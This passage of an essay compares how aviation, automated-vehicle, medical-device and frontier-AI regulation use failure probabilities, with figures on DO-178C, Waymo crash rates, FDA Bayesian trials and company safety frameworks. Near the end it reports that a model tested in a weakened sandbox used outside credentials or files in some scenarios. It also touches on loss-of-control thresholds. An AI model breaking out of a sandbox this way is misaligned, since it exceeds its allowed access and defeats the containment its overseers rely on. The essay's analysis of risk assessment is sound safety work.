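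European and American regulations require a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". The guidance translates this as a probability of the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour or less, and describes such a failure as one not expected to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 75,000 hours, they accumulate 375 million hours, and a failure exactly at the limit has a 31% chance of happening at least once, so "not expected" is a fair description. If all 100 possible failures were at the limit, the fleet would have about 38 catastrophic accidents, but in practice most of them should be far below it.

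The guidance defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times engineers predict the failure will happen over the fleet's life, divided by the fleet's total flight hours. This is a frequency, unlike the NRC's average over beliefs. Manufacturers calculate it with fault trees and component failure rates, and the rules don't require a confidence level or a distribution of belief about the result. Nobody could test an aircraft for long enough to confirm it, since Butler and Finelli calculated a test time of more than a million years.

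Fixed design rules therefore matter a great deal, such as the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates it to be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revised its regulation in 2024 to state this rule explicitly for aircraft systems in general, as the European regulation already did. The new text also covers faults that can stay hidden for more than one flight. If such a fault and one further failure could together cause a catastrophe, the manufacturer must show that another layer of protection would be impractical, that the further failure is improbable by itself, and that the hidden faults are present on no more than 1 flight in 1,000. So a manufacturer can't reach 1 in a billion by combining a very reliable part with a backup that may have been broken for months.

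These rules apply only if the manufacturer recognises the failure as catastrophic. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly correct this, and rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. That rating allowed a single failure to trigger it. Two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The software did what its specification required, so the fatal error was in Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react.

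### Software without a failure rate

An aircraft's fault trees contain failure rates for pumps, wires and computers, but none for software. Instead, DO-178C, the 2011 industry standard that regulators accept for airborne software, assigns each program a level based on the worst harm it could contribute to. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet.

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
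| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | No calculation required | D | 26 |

The objectives cover how developers write, review and test the program. The developers must trace every piece of code to a requirement, and at level A they must show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. People who did not do the work must check much of it.

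The standard warns engineers not to read the levels as failure rates. Meeting level A does not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, so a safety analyst can't enter that figure in a fault tree. The committee behind an earlier version looked for ways to estimate the probability that errors remain in a program, and concluded that none gave results reliable enough for this purpose.

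When a manufacturer reports that a flight control system fails less than once in a billion hours, the figure covers the hardware, on the assumption that the software is correct. In Ord and colleagues' terms, it is the probability of failure given that part of the argument is sound. Regulators leave the risk of software error unquantified and rely on the development process to make it small.

Not assigning software errors a probability could look like evasion, since the errors can still happen. One reply is Littlewood and Strigini's point that good practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it has any particular failure rate. Another is that airliners have flown for decades on software developed this way, with very few accidents due to coding errors. That record supports the practice as a whole, but it can't show which of the 71 objectives matter, or whether they would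 work as well for another kind of program.

### Machine learning in aircraft

A neural network can meet some of these objectives without becoming any safer. The code that runs it consists mostly of multiplications and additions, with hardly any decisions, so a handful of tests can exercise all of it. The program could therefore pass a level A coverage test even if the network mistakes a motorway for a runway. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and developers cannot trace any individual parameter to a requirement.

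Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). They found that each industry combines fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of probability. They argue that AI needs both, but that strong fixed guarantees are hard to give when developers don't understand a system's internal logic.

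The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes to keep the existing safety requirements as far as possible and develop new ways to show that a learned system meets them. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight. Assessors can examine a finished network once and treat every update as a new design, but a network that learns in service may have changed since they examined it. The FAA wants to start with uses where a failure would do little harm and move to riskier ones as it gains experience. It has not proposed a general failure rate that networks must meet, so the limit still depends on how a failure would affect the aircraft.

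A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes a process called learning assurance, which adds steps for data and training to the usual ones for software. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test the trained network on data not used in its development. They also have to provide numerical bounds on how much worse the network may perform on new data. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them.

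EASA departs from the practice for conventional software by asking for numerical bounds on the statistical performance of learned components, as Delseny and colleagues recommended. As in other PAC guarantees, the probability is over random draws of the data. The standard bounds are very loose for large networks, so applicants will probably rely more on testing the finished network.

Even a good test result is hard to convert into a probability of failure per flight hour. Suppose a network locates the runway in ten camera images per second and is wrong about one image in 1,000. The aircraft is in danger only if the network is wrong five times in a row. If errors were independent, that would happen about 4 times in 100 billion hours, well within the limit for a catastrophic failure. But successive images are nearly identical, so low sun that causes an error in one will probably cause an error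 in the next. If one error in 100 starts a run of five, the aircraft is in danger about once every three hours.

In the concept paper, EASA also anticipated that it would not at first accept learned components at the two most demanding software levels. This limit is similar to the one at Sizewell B, and both exist because the available evidence cannot support a stronger claim. A manufacturer who wants to use a network for a more critical task can have a conventional program check its output. That works well if the check is simple, such as whether a commanded turn is too steep. To check whether the network has found the right runway, the program needs another way of finding it, such as satellite navigation, and the safety case then depends on how often both are wrong together.

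## How rules for cars, medical software and frontier AI use probabilities

Neural networks already detect pedestrians and other vehicles for driverless taxis, a more critical job than aviation regulators expect to give them at first. Car regulators have therefore had to decide sooner what developers of these systems must show. The European Union included a failure rate in its rules, but only in a footnote.

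### One death in ten million hours

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must keep a vehicle free of "unreasonable safety risks" compared with similar transport services. They choose their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, careful human driving and the state of the art. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on European accident data, as a criterion that "could be considered".

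A manufacturer may use another measure, as long as it shows that the risk is not unreasonable. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the European Commission's research centre, calls the footnote "merely one example" and lists injuries, collisions and the energy of impacts as alternatives. Like the footnote, the guide isn't binding.

The European figure of one death per 10 million hours is fairly strict. The American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 per 100 million miles, is equivalent to 3.3 deaths per 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour. By the rule of three, confirming the European figure takes 30 million hours without a death. The EU's scheme for driverless vehicles allows at most 1,500 registrations per type per year, and 1,500 cars driving ten hours a day would take five and a half years to accumulate those hours.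 If their death rate were exactly at the limit, they would kill someone about every 22 months.

The European Commission wants to exempt automated valet parking from this cap first, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The amendment limits such cars to 30 km/h and does not change the footnote.

Nobody can confirm the rate by driving before approval, so manufacturers who use it have to calculate it. One method in the guide is to simulate many traffic situations and weight each by how often it occurs. In an invented example, a child runs out from behind a van once in 1,000 hours, and the simulated car kills the child once in 100,000 such cases. This situation contributes 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a tenth of the allowance. If children run out once in 100 hours instead, the situation uses up the whole allowance, even though the car hasn't changed. Another method divides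 the allowed rate among faults that have to occur together before anyone is hurt, which works only if the faults are sufficiently independent. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend combining such calculations with qualitative arguments.

The regulation also contains requirements that don't involve probability. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If another vehicle cuts in and the car is closing on it at 60 km/h, the car must avoid a collision whenever more than 1.64 seconds remain before impact, provided the other vehicle was visible in time. The calculated death rate applies to the situations that such rules don't cover.

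### A careful and competent driver

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that under these rules an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and keep monitoring their cars after release.

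Manufacturers present a safety case, a structured set of claims with evidence for each. The draft global text had general demands, such as that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Each country still has to decide how much of the text to adopt, and the firm thought the United States almost certainly wouldn't write it into its own regulations.

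Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, but sets no failure rate. The government's draft principles for applying this standard are based on five kinds of behaviour, including anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final version to go to Parliament in 2027.

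Judging safety by behaviour works well for human drivers. A British driving test lasts about 40 minutes, and by the rule of three an examiner can learn almost nothing about the risk of rare accidents in that time. The examiner relies on long experience of how people who can handle a roundabout go on to handle other situations on the road. Nobody has that experience with a new neural network, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety for the network than for a learner driver.

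A careful driver is also a harder standard to meet than an average one. About 30% of American road deaths involve a drunk driver, and drunk drivers cover few of the miles, so excluding them would lower the benchmark death rate by nearly 30%. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that the EU's 10⁻⁷ comes from accident data for all drivers and doesn't reflect how well careful ones perform.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a benchmark for safety-critical AI, because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people do. Still, people reasonably ask whether they are better off with these cars on the road, and the comparison with humans answers that question.

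### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has the best data on this question. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. In the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

For injuries, that is enough driving to rule out luck. Kalra and Paddock's rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles gives an idea of the numbers. Over 270 million miles it makes about 208, and 82% fewer is 37. With a count of 37, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 75% to 87%. (City streets have more injuries per mile than the national average, so Waymo's real counts are probably higher and its interval narrower.)

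The choice of "comparable" drivers could cause a larger error than chance could. If the human rate used in the comparison were twice the true rate, the true reduction would be 64%. The advantage would disappear only if the rate used were more than five times the true rate. An error that large is hard to believe, even though a company has an obvious interest in a flattering benchmark.

The evidence on deaths is far weaker. Human drivers at the national rate would be involved in about three deaths over this distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the 95% upper bound would be 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, which is the human rate. One death would raise the bound to 1.8. The bound also depends on which deaths are counted. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. A count of every fatal crash involving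 a Waymo includes this one, although no software could have done much to prevent it.

It is plausible that deaths fall by the same 82% as injuries, since fewer crashes should mean fewer deaths, but the ratio of deaths to injuries depends on speed. Most of Waymo's miles were on city streets, because it opened freeway rides to the public only in late 2025. Even if a tenth of the miles had been on freeways, with no deaths, the upper bound on the freeway death rate would be 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human average.

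On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, Fortune reports. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. It then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Its city service continued at more than half a million rides a week.

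This episode would appear in the crash statistics as a few uneventful miles. It is alarming anyway, because several cars made the same kind of mistake in the same place, as we would expect of cars that share their software. If a crew had been on the road, it could have killed several people in one night. California's decision is consistent with the 82%, which is an average over past driving and is weak evidence of how the cars behave around closed freeways.

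The average also covers many versions of the software. Suppose a new version has driven 10 million miles. At the injury rate assumed above, the old software would have been involved in 1.4 injuries on average over that distance. A new version twice as dangerous would average 2.8, but about half the time it would be involved in two or fewer, so the early record would probably not reveal the greater danger. Under Zhao and colleagues' calculation for a replaced version, the old miles count for the new software only as far as somebody can justify believing that it is no worse. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of them with no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

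### Priors and error rates in medicine

Medical regulators have had to decide how much weight to give earlier studies or the record of a device's earlier version. In 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices, which include software for diagnosis and treatment. A company may use a prior based on earlier studies. But the FDA also asks a frequentist question: how often would the planned trial, if repeated many times, lead it to approve a bad device?

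Suppose a company wants to show that a device causes complications in fewer than 10% of patients. It will treat 100 patients, and the trial succeeds if the posterior probability of the claim reaches 95%. In an earlier study, 5 of 100 patients had complications. The company starts from a flat prior and then has to decide how much weight to give the earlier study.

| Weight of the earlier study | Complications allowed in the new trial | Chance of approval if the true rate is 10% | Chance of approval if the true rate is 5% |
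| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 2.4% | 44% |
| Each patient counts as a fifth | 5 | 5.8% | 62% |
| Full | 7 | 21% | 87% |

Using the earlier study makes a good device much more likely to be approved, but it also makes approval of a bad one nine times as likely. If the study counted at full weight, the company would be 94.6% sure of its claim before treating any new patients. The 2010 guidance recommends that the prior probability of a claim stay below the level that counts as success, and this prior is only just below it. A drone developer who starts out 90% sure that the controller is perfect would not meet that recommendation with a 90% target.

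If the FDA required an error rate of at most 5%, the company could again allow only four complications, and the earlier study would make no difference. The 21% error rate applies to a device whose true complication rate is exactly 10%, and the earlier study makes that rate unlikely. That is why the 2010 guidance allows a somewhat higher error rate when the prior information is good. The company and the FDA have to agree on the prior before the trial, so that nobody can choose it to suit the result.

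In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian trials of drugs and biological products. Companies can set the required posterior probability so that the error rate over repeated trials stays at the usual level. If the FDA agrees that the prior fairly summarizes what is known, they can instead interpret the posterior probability directly and judge the design by how often it leads to a correct decision, averaged over the prior. The draft isn't binding and doesn't cover devices, but it goes further than the 2010 guidance towards accepting a degree of belief as the main result.

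Much medical software doesn't need a prior, because its errors are common enough to measure in a trial. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs. In the trial behind that decision, it detected 87.2% of cases (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%), against a goal of 85%. It missed about one case in eight, which is tolerable for a screening test that patients can repeat.

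Under the 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical software, developers who classify a program by the harm it could do must assume a 100% probability that it will fail. The classification then depends on how bad the harm would be and what safeguards exist outside the program. Aviation engineers also lack a probability for rare and dangerous software faults, but they leave software failure out of their fault trees.

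The FDA also lets makers of medical devices that use machine learning submit a plan for future changes with the original application. The plan describes what they may retrain, how they will test the result and what performance it must reach. If a new version stays within the plan, the company can release it without another application. This is a better way to handle new versions than assuming an old version's record still applies, as long as the company can measure the relevant errors in a test of reasonable size.

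### Laws that count the deaths but not the probability

No company could run such a test for the harms that worry the regulators of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Those harms are biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control over the AI.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of models that pose "systemic" risks, and developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in 2025. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, either in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", or in numbers. The Code sets no maximum probability, but signatories must define measurable tiers of risk and justify which tiers are acceptable. The tiers must refer to a model's capabilities and may also include estimates of risk.

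California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities but must explain how they chose them.

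New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Neither version sets a probability at which the risk becomes unreasonable.

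The two American laws define the amount of harm in numbers but describe its probability only with adjectives such as "material". A 1 in 1,000 chance of 51 deaths might count as "material", but so might a 1 in 10 million chance. Courts may eventually set a threshold, but most likely after something has gone wrong.

### What the companies commit to

Twelve companies had published their own frontier safety frameworks by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

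All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and none combined a severity with a probability. OpenAI counts harm as severe once it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it sets no limit on how likely such harm may be. xAI used a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for misuse, and set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and expressly declined to attach acceptance criteria to them.

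The companies were no more precise about their safeguards. None had committed to a measurable standard, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get around a model's restrictions. Some did give numbers for capabilities. For example, OpenAI's threshold for self-improving AI is making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

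Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for this kind of risk management, and their criteria presuppose that a company should state a probability. Someone who thinks such probabilities are worthless would grade the frameworks differently. They also graded only documents, and acknowledge that a company's practice may be better or worse than its document. But none of the frameworks states a probability, and that doesn't depend on how one weights the criteria.

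California's law may even discourage developers from making precise commitments. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to keep a risk "acceptable" than a promise to keep it below 1 in 10,000.

### What "low" means

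Developers' reports on particular models follow the same pattern. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The numerical evidence included tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, where the model used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

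The 3.1% is a share of scenarios that the testers wrote to tempt the model. To turn it into a yearly probability of serious harm, we would need to estimate how often such temptations arise in real use, how often the model would give in when it didn't suspect a test, and how often real damage would follow. Nobody has good figures for these. Anthropic's "low" is a judgement about all the evidence together, much like the experts' judgement that the Sizewell B software deserved a claim of 1 in 1,000, but without a number.

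People read such words very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The range could be far wider for a catastrophe, since people ordinarily call both a 1 in 50 chance and a 1 in 50,000 chance "low".

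One remedy is to publish a scale that matches phrases to probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for at most 1%. That scale would need more categories at the low end to be useful for disasters, because its lowest category covers both a 1 in 100 risk and a 1 in a billion risk.

### Thresholds of ability and thresholds of risk

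People usually defend capability thresholds by saying that testers can find out whether a model has crossed one. Koessler and colleagues compare three things a regulator could limit. The computing power used in training is the easiest to measure but the poorest guide to danger. The AI Act uses it as a first filter, at 10²⁵ operations. Capabilities are a better guide and still fairly easy to test. Risk is what we care about, but it is the hardest to estimate.

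There is also a good case for describing risk in words instead of numbers. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 implied that its team knew more than it did, and a company's estimate of 1 in 100,000 for an AI catastrophe would deserve even less trust. A plain statement that a model can't yet do the dangerous thing may be more honest, and outsiders can check it.

This argument gets weaker as models improve. Once a model can do the dangerous thing, safety depends on its safeguards, who wants to misuse it and what it tends to do by itself. If twice as many criminals try to misuse it, for example, the risk may double while every capability score stays the same. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds often neglect such outside factors, and that they work poorly for some harms that performance tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. Stelling and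 colleagues gave ten of the twelve companies 10% or less for tracking how the outside risk changes.

Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to persuade itself, after an awkward test result, that the result is acceptable. The company can also replace one safeguard with a better one without changing the limit. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues found clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks that let the companies judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Under Anthropic's clause, the company might lower its own requirements if a rival already has a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that the risk Anthropic adds is then small. Each company could follow that reasoning correctly while the total risk kept rising.

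None of this improves the estimates, but a rough number with a wide range can still be useful if the developer shows how it was calculated. Critics can then see, for example, that most of the risk comes from one guess about how many groups would attempt an attack, and dispute that guess. They couldn't do this if the developer had only rated the risk "low".

Touzet and colleagues propose that AI regulation combine such numbers with fixed guarantees. Developers would set out the paths from a hazard to harm and estimate the probability of each step, taking account of how the steps depend on one another. Independent experts would audit the result, and a regulator would compare it with a limit fixed beforehand. Touzet and colleagues leave the choice of limit to policymakers. For the worst outcomes, developers would also have to show that certain events can't happen.

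The European car rules already take roughly this approach, combining a fixed requirement that the car must never hit a particular pedestrian with a calculated death rate for the rest. It is harder to find a fixed requirement for a language model. A developer can ensure that a model has no password for a DNA-synthesis company's ordering system and check this with ordinary software, but no comparable check can show that the model will never talk somebody into placing the order. Touzet and colleagues therefore want research into AI systems whose safety developers can verify. Until that research succeeds, most of the promise of safety will have to rest on estimates.
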